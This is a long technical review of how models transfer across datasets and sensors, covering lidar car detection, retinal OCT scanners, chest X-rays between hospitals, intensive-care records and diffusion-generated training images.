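Using ten labelled scenes worked better on five of the six transfers. Labelled scenes can also correct mistakes in position or differences in what counts as a car. For instance, Waymo labels every kind of vehicle as a car, while nuScenes labels some pick-ups as trucks.

The size correction needs only three averages from the target. Wang and colleagues took them from the target's labels, but also tried estimating them from car sales figures. The average car sold in the United States was 0.75 metres longer than in Germany, close to the 0.78-metre difference between KITTI and the other datasets. Results with the sales figures were slightly worse than with the labels, but still much better than without a correction.

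Adding Δ to the boxes predicted by an already trained detector raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo only to 16.2 and lowered the Waymo detector's score on KITTI to 3.9. The detectors already adjust their boxes a little when the points suggest a larger or smaller car, so adding the full difference overshoots. Between datasets from the United States, where average car sizes are similar, the correction helped less and sometimes made results worse.

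### ST3D: self-training on point clouds

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, adapted detectors with unlabelled target scenes. Ordinary self-training worked poorly, partly because a detector can be sure that an object is a car and still misplace its box. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a detector on labelled source scenes, after stretching or shrinking every car by random factors.
2. Run it on the target scenes. For each box, the detector also estimates the overlap with the true box.
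3. Use boxes with an estimate of at least 0.6 as pseudo-labels and treat those below 0.25 as background. Leave the regions in between out of training.
4. Compare the boxes with those from earlier rounds. Where two match, keep the one with the higher estimate. If an old box finds no match for two rounds in a row, leave it out of training, and after three delete it.
5. Train on the pseudo-labels with gradually stronger random alterations, then return to step 2.

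Yang and colleagues used a different detector, SECOND, so their scores can't be compared with Wang's, but they also tested the size correction on SECOND.

| Source → target | Source-only | Size correction | ST3D | ST3D with size correction | Target-trained | Gap closed by ST3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 27.5 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 75% |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 17.9 | 21.2 | 54.1 | 62.6 | 73.5 | 65% |
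| Waymo → Lyft | 54.3 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 34% |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 34.9 | 17% |

(For nuScenes → KITTI the paper prints a share of 59.5%, which does not fit its own scores.)

Most of the gain in adapting from Waymo to KITTI came from random scaling, before self-training began. Random scaling alone raised the score from 27.5 to 54.7 without using any target data. Self-training without random scaling reached only 34.8, because the pseudo-labels kept the wrong box sizes.

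Self-training helped more once the boxes were about the right size. Starting from the size-corrected detector, ordinary self-training raised the score from 59.2 to 65.9, and ST3D's additions raised it to 73.4, level with the target-trained detector. This is consistent with the street-scene results, where self-training also worked best from a model that was already mostly right.

ST3D gained only three points when adapting a detector from Waymo to nuScenes, but 36 points when adapting one from nuScenes to KITTI, whose scenes are denser. Yang and colleagues observe that adapting to a sensor with fewer beams is hard and the reverse is relatively easy. The cities and cars also differ between the datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of beams.

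Raising the threshold for pseudo-labels from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered the score on KITTI from 73.4 to 66.2, because too few boxes remained. Yang and colleagues could measure this drop because they had KITTI's labels.

### Where transfer between lidars still fails

These results are for cars and may not hold for other objects. Wang and colleagues found that pedestrian sizes differ less between datasets than car sizes do, so they expected a size correction to help less with pedestrians. *RoAD Benchmark* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested lidar classifiers across Waymo, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, while also changing the list of classes. Transfer was limited for objects other than vehicles, for new classes, and where the target dataset divided a class more finely than the source.

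Lee and colleagues also updated classifiers on one dataset after another. The classifiers forgot what they had learned earlier, and adaptation made them forget faster. Lee and colleagues attribute the forgetting to self-supervised training and to feature collapse, in which the model represents different objects almost identically.

Detectors still lose a lot of accuracy when differences in car size are unlikely to be the cause. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports that a detector trained on Argoverse 2 did very badly on nuScenes, and attributes this to the different lidar sensors. Cars in the first Argoverse dataset are on average only 13 centimetres shorter than those in nuScenes. If Argoverse 2 is similar, correcting for car size would change little.

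The sensor's position matters too. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that nuScenes and ONCE, a Chinese dataset with a 40-beam lidar, both used a main sensor on the roof of a passenger car. Results from pairs of datasets like these may not hold for a bus or lorry, whose sensors are mounted higher.

General feature alignment works poorly when the sensor's mounting and sampling pattern change, according to *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026). The paper's method uses no target scans. During training, the network also learns to complete the scene, which gives it more complete information about the scene than labels on single points do. The scene-completion part of the network is not needed after training.

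### A second retinal scanner

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures how near-infrared light reflects from the layers of the retina and builds a three-dimensional scan. As with lidar, the device affects how the same object appears in the data, but the retina behind the scan does not change with the device. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, built a system around this fact. It decides how urgently a patient at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London needs to see a specialist, in two stages:

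scan → tissue map → referral.

A segmentation network first labels each part of the scan as one of 15 classes, such as a healthy layer, fluid or an imaging artefact. It learned from 877 scans from Topcon devices, with about three of the 128 slices in each scan labelled by hand. A second network takes only the resulting map as input and classifies the case as urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation. It learned from the maps of 14,884 scans with known referral decisions.

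The system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients. The two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the same scans.

De Fauw and colleagues then tested their system on scans of 116 patients taken with a Spectralis scanner, made by Heidelberg Engineering. The error rate rose to 46.6%. Tissue looked different in these scans, and the segmentation network wrongly marked the differences as extra retinal layers, so the second network received an incorrect map.

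To fix this, the researchers labelled 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans and retrained the segmentation network on these and the original 877, leaving the referral network unchanged. The error rate fell from 46.6% to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients), a drop far too large to be chance. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%, so the result is not evidence that the system worked better on the new scanner than on the old one.

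The other scanner tested, a Zeiss Cirrus, differed less from the original. Retraining with six labelled scans reduced the error rate on 61 scans from 16.4% to 9.8%, or from ten mistakes to six. These counts are too small to measure the benefit precisely.

### Why the repair stayed in one part

Fluid under the retina looks different on the two scanners but calls for the same referral. A new scanner therefore changes the step from scan to map but not the step from map to referral. Once the segmentation network produces correct maps again, what the second network has learned about diseases still applies.

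The split also changes which labels a hospital has to collect. A tissue label needs only the scan and an expert, whereas a reliable referral label depends on how the patient's case turned out, which De Fauw and colleagues took from later clinical records. Labelling tissue still takes a lot of work, and Mukherjee, De Silva and colleagues (2024) note in *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms* that the work of outlining layers has held back the use of segmentation algorithms across OCT devices. But labelling three or four slices in each of 152 scans is far less work than making 14,884 referral decisions.

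On the original scanner, the two-stage system was no more accurate than a single network that went straight from scan to referral. Both had an error rate of 5.5%. But if the appearance of the scans changed, the single network would have no separate part to retrain, so it would need referral labels from the new scanner, which De Fauw and colleagues did not need for their two-stage system.

The map contains only the 15 classes, so the second network cannot use anything else in the scan. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out other uses, such as measuring subtle textures, unless the map carries more information. They also tested within a single hospital group, so their results show what happens when the scanner changes but give little evidence about patients elsewhere.

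The system uses five copies of the segmentation network, and their maps differed strongly on Spectralis scans. This disagreement was a warning that required no labels. After retraining, the copies agreed on most structures.

### Equal in validation, unequal on a new camera

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained models on the same data with the same settings, varying only random choices such as the starting weights. The models for diagnosing retinal images did equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their performance differed on images from a type of camera absent from training.

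D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out source data. A simple case has two features, a lesion and a slight blur around it. Suppose that on the familiar cameras both equal 1 in diseased eyes and 0 in healthy ones. A model adds them with weights a and b:

score = a × lesion + b × blur.

Any weights that sum to 1 give perfect scores in validation. If a sharper camera removes the blur, that feature is always 0. In diseased eyes, a model with weights 1 and 0 then still scores 1, one with equal weights scores 0.5, and one with weights 0 and 1 scores 0. More validation images from the old cameras would not distinguish the three models, because the two features always have the same value in those images.

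Training another copy would not fix the failures that Wang and colleagues found in car detection, because all detectors trained on small cars learn to draw small boxes. With underspecification, by contrast, a good model may already be among the copies, but only a test on the new camera can identify it. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to test each model in the setting and on the patients it will serve.

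### Foundation models across scanner makers

A foundation model might reduce the need for remedies for dataset bias by learning from a wider range of images. Results for retinal scans are mixed. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, describe a study by Ndipenoch and colleagues that used scans from three manufacturers' OCT devices. The study compared an adapted version of SAM, a general model trained to outline objects in photographs, with variants of nnU-Net, which configures a segmentation network for each dataset. The nnU-Net variants performed slightly better.

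*MIRAGE* (2025) reports a large advantage for a retinal-image foundation model on a dataset not used for training. On familiar OCT datasets, MIRAGE had an average Dice score of 78.5 and nnU-Net 78.9. On the new dataset, MIRAGE scored 91.1, nnU-Net 61.2 and three other specialised networks about 47. The new dataset must have been easier, since MIRAGE did better on it than on familiar data, but that does not explain the 30-point lead over nnU-Net. Different datasets can come from the same maker's scanners, so this result is weaker evidence about changing scanners than Ndipenoch's.

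Leaving out one maker at a time gives a more direct test. *SD-RetinaNet* (2025) tests a semi-supervised method this way on scans from Spectralis, Topcon and Cirrus devices. In the hardest version, the model trains only on Spectralis scans and is tested on scans from the other two.

In Kutlusan and Li's own experiments on images of the bowel, breast and skin, an adapted foundation model, DINOv2, outperformed networks trained from scratch on all eight external test sets. It had no advantage on familiar data when training images were plentiful, and it missed small lesions more often. Pretraining on retinal images in particular may matter less. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) found that compact general-purpose networks performed nearly as well as the much larger RETFound, a retinal foundation model, on most of four diagnostic tasks.

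### Corrections and labels against unlabelled data

The size correction worked best when one known, measurable difference caused most of the errors. From Waymo to KITTI, the correction used only three average measurements and scored 59.2, close to the 61.8 from ST3D's self-training on unlabelled scenes. From Waymo to Lyft, where cars are of similar size, the correction brought no improvement, while self-training gained five points. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the correction also gained little from nuScenes to KITTI, although the cars differ in size, so correcting a known difference does not always help much.

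Ten labelled scenes did about as well as self-training, as far as the studies allow a comparison. In Wang's tests, the labelled scenes closed 69% of the gap for a Waymo-trained detector on KITTI's moderately difficult cars. ST3D, a self-training method, closed 75% in Yang's tests, which used another detector and a slightly different definition of difficulty. Self-training also required thresholds for pseudo-labels and a record of earlier rounds, which the labelled scenes did not. On street photographs, a small labelled set had beaten adaptation without labels.

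De Fauw and colleagues did not try adapting to the second retinal scanner with unlabelled scans, so there is no result to compare with their 3.4%. Self-training would have had to start from maps with false layers, whereas training on the 152 labelled scans corrected those errors directly.

A team with a new sensor needs some labelled examples from it, because D'Amour's results show that tests on the old sensor can't reveal which model will work on the new one. The team may also need labels to find out what to correct. Wang and colleagues identified car size as the main problem by comparing predicted boxes with the true ones in the target data, and then needed only sales figures to correct for it.

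## Chest X-rays and intensive-care records moved between hospitals

A chest X-ray carries traces of the hospital that took it, which a model can use to estimate how likely the patient is to be ill. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, measured how this affects pneumonia classifiers. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai in New York 42,396, and a network in Indiana 3,807. Pneumonia made up 1.2% of the images at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

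The researchers trained one network on each of the two larger collections and a third on both, and kept Indiana for testing. The table gives each model's AUROC.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The NIH model scored 0.107 less than the local model at Mount Sinai, while the Mount Sinai model scored 0.033 less than the local model at NIH. Indiana had no local model for comparison, and scores there are uncertain by 0.07 to 0.08 in either direction because it had only 39 images with pneumonia.

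The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test, far above any other score in the table, but on each hospital's patients separately it did about as well as the local model. Its fall to 0.815 in Indiana is misleading because the 0.931 was unusually high. The 0.815 was the highest Indiana score of the three models.

### How a model gains by recognising the hospital

Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

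Knowing the hospital helps because pneumonia is much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. In the invented hospitals at the start, a white patch was eight times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. A patient with such a patch would have an 81% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 9% chance at NIH, so a network that can tell the hospitals apart can give the right probability at both.

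Adjusting predictions for a hospital's pneumonia rate multiplies every patient's odds there by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking within that hospital. It changes the ranking a lot in the mixed test, where about 92% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it come from NIH. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without, ranking them by hospital alone, ignoring the lungs, puts them in the right order 73% of the time and ties 25% of the time. Counting a tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

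The same problem can arise inside a single hospital. A network could tell whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers found only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different makers, and that one department stored its images with black and white reversed.

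### Changing how common pneumonia was

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Pneumonia cases made up 5% of every set, but they varied how many of those cases came from each hospital. The mixed test sets had the same split of cases between hospitals as the training sets.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on the mixed test | AUROC in Indiana |
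|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal shares, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the mixed test. Every unequal division raised the mixed score and lowered the Indiana score. In the two most extreme sets, ranking by hospital alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76, higher than the balanced network's 0.739.

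The experiment shows convincingly that higher mixed scores did not bring better performance at Indiana. The uncertainty intervals for Indiana overlap, however, so it does not prove that any one imbalance made the network worse there. A team choosing by the mixed score would have taken the 0.899 model, which had the lowest Indiana score of the five.

### Removing a known cue

One remedy is to identify the misleading cue and train the network to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) does this for the direction of the X-ray beam. Portable machines usually send the beam from front to back, and doctors order portable X-rays for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so the beam's direction is correlated with how ill a patient is.

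The method resembles DANN, but the adversary predicts the direction instead of the dataset. The resulting model did better on an outside hospital's data than models trained in the ordinary way or with earlier methods for handling such cues. The method requires someone to have noticed the cue and recorded it for each image. At Mount Sinai, nobody noticed the reversed images until after the experiment.

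### Group-robust training and invariant risk minimisation

Methods for domain generalisation, which see no data from the target hospital, try to avoid misleading cues without a list of them.

Group-robust training, or GroupDRO, minimises the loss at whichever training hospital has the highest loss:

minimise over f: the largest Rₑ(f) over all training hospitals e,

where Rₑ(f) is the average loss of model f at hospital e. Suppose one model has error rates of 5% and 20% at two hospitals and another has 10% and 12%. If 90% of the patients come from the first hospital, the averages are 6.5% and 10.2%, so ordinary training prefers the first model. GroupDRO prefers the second, because 12% is better than 20%. It protects against a new hospital that resembles the worst training hospital, but not against a cue that works at all the training hospitals and fails elsewhere.

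Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. It looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best one at every hospital. The practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + γ × (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ],

where w multiplies all the model's predictions and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If a hospital's loss would fall when the predictions were scaled up or down a little, the slope is not zero and the model pays a penalty.

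Suppose 80% of portable X-rays show pneumonia at one hospital and 40% at another of the same size. A model that relies on whether an X-ray is portable predicts 60% for all of them, which is too low for the first hospital and too high for the second. With squared error, the slopes over these patients are −0.24 and +0.24, so each hospital adds 0.058γ to the total. A sign in the lungs that meant a 60% chance of pneumonia at both hospitals would add nothing, so a large γ pushes the model to rely on that sign instead.

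But IRM can also penalize a model for using genuine signs of disease. A patient whose X-ray shows the white patch has an 81% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 9% at NIH, only because the disease is more common at Mount Sinai. IRM would therefore discourage the model from relying on the patch, much as it would with the portable machine. Feature alignment has a similar weakness here, because the hospitals' pneumonia rates differ by 33 percentage points.

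### Ordinary training as the one to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common set of tests for domain generalization methods. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021), none of the 15 methods tested on seven image benchmarks consistently did significantly better than ordinary training on the pooled data.

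DomainBed also explains some of the earlier successes. Researchers had often tested their methods on Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour predicts its label during training but misleads the model during testing. Using the test domain to choose settings is a form of oracle selection, and most of the reported gains disappeared when researchers stopped doing it.

Zhang and colleagues adapted DomainBed to hospital data and compared ordinary training with seven alternatives. For X-rays, they trained on two American collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and tested on 99,934 images from PadChest, the only collection from outside the United States. They used held-out images from the training hospitals to choose settings. The AUROCs below are averages over five repetitions.

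| Training | Pneumonia | Eight findings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.718 | 0.862 |
| GroupDRO | 0.725 | 0.856 |
| IRM | 0.711 | 0.857 |
| CORAL | 0.756 | 0.855 |
| MLDG, a meta-learning method | 0.600 | 0.803 |
| Ordinary, on PadChest's own images | 0.841 | 0.894 |

CORAL closed 31% of the gap for pneumonia, but its lead of 0.038 over ordinary training was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions of ordinary training, 0.053. CORAL had no lead on the eight findings. With only two training collections, a method also has little chance to learn which relations hold everywhere. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which IRM fails unless the training domains cover enough of the possible variation.

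Their second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a patient's records. They used 30,680 patients from eICU, a collection of records from American hospitals, training models on three regions and testing them on the South. Ordinary training scored 0.879 there, higher than the 0.852 of a model trained only on southern patients. This left no gap for the other methods to close, so they could only match ordinary training or do worse, and strengthening their penalties lowered their scores.

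So the researchers created a gap by adding a false cue to the records. The cue was a copy of the true outcome, but it was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South. Ordinary training fell to 0.305, far below guessing. IRM scored 0.347 and the best method scored 0.400. A model that ignored the cue would have scored about 0.88.

Changing how models were selected helped more. When Zhang and colleagues chose settings using a separate group of patients for whom the cue was wrong half the time, the score for ordinary training rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and the score for IRM reached 0.733. They had designed this group to expose reliance on the cue, so validation data from a real hospital might help less. Still, researchers can reject a bad model by testing it on labelled data from one extra hospital, even if they don't know what is wrong with it.

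### When the same X-ray gets a different label

The labels also differed between the hospitals in Zech's study. People labeled Indiana's images by reading the radiologists' reports, while NIH used software with hand-written rules. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained software on 405 reports, and it counted an image as pneumonia if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues say that this rule was more liberal than the others and may explain part of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate, along with its sicker patients.

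In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues concluded that X-ray models fail to generalise more because of differences in the labels than because of differences in the images. That would help explain why methods aimed at the images gained so little in Zhang's tests.

A difference in labelling rules, such as the two hospitals' different definitions of sepsis, is a form of concept shift, which unlabelled data can't reveal. If a hospital with a liberal rule trains a model for one with a strict rule, and their images are otherwise identical, the unlabelled images won't show that the rules differ.

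When two hospitals' images have the same distribution but the hospitals label them differently, importance weighting, feature alignment and self-training don't move a model trained on the liberal labelling rule towards the strict one. Importance weighting gives every image a weight of 1, feature alignment has no difference to remove, and self-training adds pseudo-labels that follow the liberal rule.

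The damage depends on how the rules differ. If the strict hospital simply demands stronger evidence, the model may still rank patients correctly and only overestimate their risk. Some local labels would then be enough to correct the probabilities. But if the hospitals disagree about which signs count as pneumonia, the ranking is wrong too, and the model needs retraining.

AUROC does not measure errors in the predicted probabilities. The journal version of Zech's study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), also reports how steeply the actual rate of pneumonia rose with the predicted risk. This slope should be 1, but it was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai model made predictions for NIH and 10.4 when the NIH model made predictions for Mount Sinai. Differences in labels and disease prevalence probably both contributed.

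### CLUDA: from Boston to Amsterdam

Adaptation without labels has had some success with patient records. In *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series*, Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang (2022) introduced a method called CLUDA and tested it on intensive-care records from 49,351 stays in Boston and 19,840 in Amsterdam. Each record contains 41 measurements, such as heart rate and blood sugar, for every hour of up to two days.

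CLUDA trains a network in this way:

1. Make two altered copies of each record by hiding its early hours, a random stretch of time or whole measurements, and by adding noise.
2. Train the network to give the two copies similar features and to give other records different ones.
3. Use a domain head with gradient reversal, as in DANN, to make the two hospitals' features harder to tell apart.
4. Pull each target record towards the most similar source record.
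5. Train a classifier on the source labels at the same time.

The loss for step 2 is

−log [ exp(q·k/τ) / (exp(q·k/τ) + Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/τ)) ],

where q and k are the features of the two copies, the kⱼ are the features of other records, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. If the term for the matching copy is 8 and the terms for the other records sum to 2, the loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22. If the numbers are reversed, it is 1.61. The network can keep this loss low only if its features preserve what is distinctive about a patient, which a domain head alone doesn't require.

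The researchers compared CLUDA with ten other adaptation methods. They chose settings without target labels and averaged the AUROCs over ten training runs.

| Task | Source → target | Source-only | Best other method | CLUDA | Target-trained | Gap closed by CLUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 24 hours | Boston → Amsterdam | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.791 | 0.813 | 47.6% |
| Death within 24 hours | Amsterdam → Boston | 0.745 | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.831 | 34% |
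| Death in intensive care | Boston → Amsterdam | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.739 | 0.721 | More than all |
| Death in intensive care | Amsterdam → Boston | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.789 | 0.831 | 26% |

CLUDA also scored best in both directions at predicting the remaining length of stay, closing 43% and 13% of the gap. Most of the improvement probably came from steps 2 and 4. In tests on motion-sensor data without those steps, the domain head alone helped on two datasets but lowered accuracy on the third from 63.9% to 58.6%.

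Closing 47.6% of the gap raised the AUROC only from 0.771 to 0.791. This means that among pairs of one patient who will die within 24 hours and one who won't, the model ranks two more in every hundred correctly. AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms the nurses would get. The percentage also depends on the reference. CLUDA scored 0.825 in Amsterdam when it used Amsterdam's labels and Boston's unlabelled records, and against that score the adapted model closed only 37% of the gap.

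Hospitals also have less need to avoid labels for these tasks, because they record deaths and discharge dates anyway, whereas an X-ray needs someone to interpret it. The Amsterdam collection had outcomes for the 13,802 patients whose records CLUDA used as unlabelled training data. Such a hospital could train its own model, and for deaths within 24 hours the local model did better than the adapted one. The method is more useful where outcomes are missing or where a hospital has too few patients to train a good model. Ozyurt and colleagues suggest that a shortage of local patients explains the cases in which an adapted model beats the local one. Their comparison does not include the obvious alternative, fine-tuning on a few hundred local patients.

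### More data from other hospitals, or labels from this one

A hospital with its own labels can still try training on other hospitals' data as well. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested this for predicting deaths at 12 eICU hospitals, with 1,500 training and 400 test patients from each. Adding data from hospital 443 raised AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

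To choose which data to add, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, much like the naming test for photo collections. They then averaged the probability that it gave a candidate hospital's records of coming from that hospital. Values near 0.5 mean that the two hospitals are hard to distinguish, and values near 1 that they are easy to distinguish. For hospital 199, a logistic regression gave these results:

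| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Its own patients | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the others | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

More data can hurt because one simple model has to fit every hospital in the training set and may fit none of them well. A more flexible model can fit different hospitals with less compromise. With a recurrent neural network, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved the score at hospital 443.

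The similarity score only weakly predicted the change in AUROC after a model was moved to another hospital. Across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation was −0.30, so the score accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex and race predicted the change even less well. Most of the hospitals had death rates of 5% to 10%, or only 20 to 40 deaths among 400 test patients, so AUROC differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

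Zhang's X-ray results were similarly mixed. Adding the other collections to PadChest's own images raised AUROC for the eight findings from 0.894 to 0.900 but lowered it for pneumonia from 0.841 to 0.812. Differences in how the collections label pneumonia could explain the drop, but the experiment did not test this.

Zhang and colleagues advise hospitals to consider training on their own data, which did better than domain generalisation in almost all the tests. Some of those better results came from the records with a false cue, which a local model could exploit. The lead of 0.123 for pneumonia at PadChest did not depend on such a cue.

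Local training isn't a permanent solution either. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.76, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran almost a year longer.

A hospital needs fewer labels to detect a drop of that size than to confirm a gain like CLUDA's. With only 39 pneumonia cases in the Indiana data, the best model's result was uncertain by 0.07 in either direction. Reducing that to 0.02, the size of CLUDA's gain in Amsterdam, would take about 12 times as many cases, or nearly 500.

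## Synthetic patients: diffusion models that fill gaps in medical datasets

When most of the ill patients in a training set come from one hospital, a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. One remedy is to generate images of the kinds of patients the set lacks. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues tried this on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024). Their method creates new images from random noise, whereas image translation redraws existing scans.

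Earlier generators relied on adversarial training, and Osuala and colleagues found 164 publications that used it in cancer imaging alone. Ktena and colleagues, who note that the resulting images often lack variety and quality, used diffusion models instead.

### How a diffusion model draws an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. One training step works like this:

1. Take a real image x and mix it with random noise ε: noisy image = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1.
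2. Give a network the noisy image, the noise level and a code for the diagnosis. The code can also include the hospital or the patient's sex.
3. Let the network predict the noise ε.
4. Change the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual noise.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the noise is 0.5, and their weights are a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. The noisy pixel is then 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88. If the network predicts the noise correctly, it recovers the original brightness: (0.88 − 0.40) / 0.6 = 0.8.

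To create an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. It produces something that resembles the training images that have the chosen code, since there is no original to recover. Different starting noise gives a different image. Many generators, such as the one for brain scans in *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer's Disease*, carry out these steps on compressed versions of the images.

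Unlabelled images can help too. Ktena and colleagues put zeros in place of the missing diagnoses, so their network learned to predict noise both with and without a diagnosis. The difference between the two predictions shows what the diagnosis adds to the image, and amplifying that difference makes the generated images more typical of the disease.

### From generator to training set

The three experiments gave the generator different data.

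| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled source | 302,436 patches from three hospitals | 201,055 images from CheXpert | Images from a US set of 16,530 cases |
| Extra unlabelled images | 1.8 million patches from the same hospitals | None | Images from the US, Australia and Colombia |
| Generator's code | Diagnosis and hospital | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and sex, age or skin tone |
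| Generated share of classifier's training data | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Main outside test | Hospital 5 of Camelyon17 | 17,723 NIH images | 6,639 Australian images |

The researchers gave the generated images the same mix of diagnoses as the real ones, but represented every hospital or patient group equally. They could not balance the X-rays by group because the X-ray generator was conditioned only on the diagnosis. They chose the ratio of real to generated images based on performance on validation data.

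The skin generator learned from unlabelled images of the target populations, which makes that experiment a form of unsupervised domain adaptation. The other two generators used no images from the test hospitals.

### Gains on familiar and new patients

At hospital 5, the best classifier combined generated patches with random colour changes. Ktena and colleagues report a 48.5% relative improvement over a classifier trained on unaltered real patches, while the 2023 preprint by Ktena, Wiles and colleagues gives 7.7 percentage points. The figures agree if the error rate fell from about 15.9% to 8.2%. The gain over colour changes alone was 3.2%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary colour augmentation.

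An error rate of 8.2% would be close to that of SwAV, which used unlabelled patches from hospital 5. However, the SwAV study started from a much weaker baseline, so the two gains are not comparable.

The researchers also cut the labelled patches from two of the training hospitals to 1,000 or 100. Adding generated patches then raised accuracy at the training hospitals and narrowed the gap between the best and worst, by 20 points according to the article's text and 30 according to its summary table. But the generator had learned from 1.8 million unlabelled patches that the classifiers it was compared with did not use. A comparison with SwAV or Noisy Student trained on the same patches would show how much of the benefit came from generating images.

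For chest X-rays, average AUROC across five findings rose by 5.2% on the NIH images and by less on the in-distribution CheXpert images. Detection of enlarged hearts improved most, by 21.1%, while detection of partly collapsed lungs hardly improved on the NIH images. The performance gap between men and women shrank by 44.6% at NIH, and the gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7% in CheXpert. The generator received neither sex nor race, so rebalancing those groups cannot explain either change.

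In the hardest skin test, the researchers kept at most 100 training images from the less common sex. Adding generated images raised sensitivity, the share of dangerous cancers the classifier caught, by 27.3% on patients like those in the training data and by 63.5% on the Australian images. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 32.7% would count as 63.5%. The gap between the sexes on the Australian images became 7.5 times smaller. The sex that was rare in training was over-represented in the Australian set, which made the benefit of rebalancing larger there.

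Other remedies did less for the skin classifier. Repeating images from the rarer group improved sensitivity and narrowed the gap slightly. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly, brought little improvement. A combination of standard image alterations raised sensitivity but widened the gap. RandAugment, which applies random alterations, helped on familiar patients but not on the Australian images.

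Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images helped partly by making features from different populations more alike. The distance between those features was 18.6% smaller than with standard alterations. But RandAugment reduced the distance further and did worse in Australia, so closer features alone do not explain the improvement.

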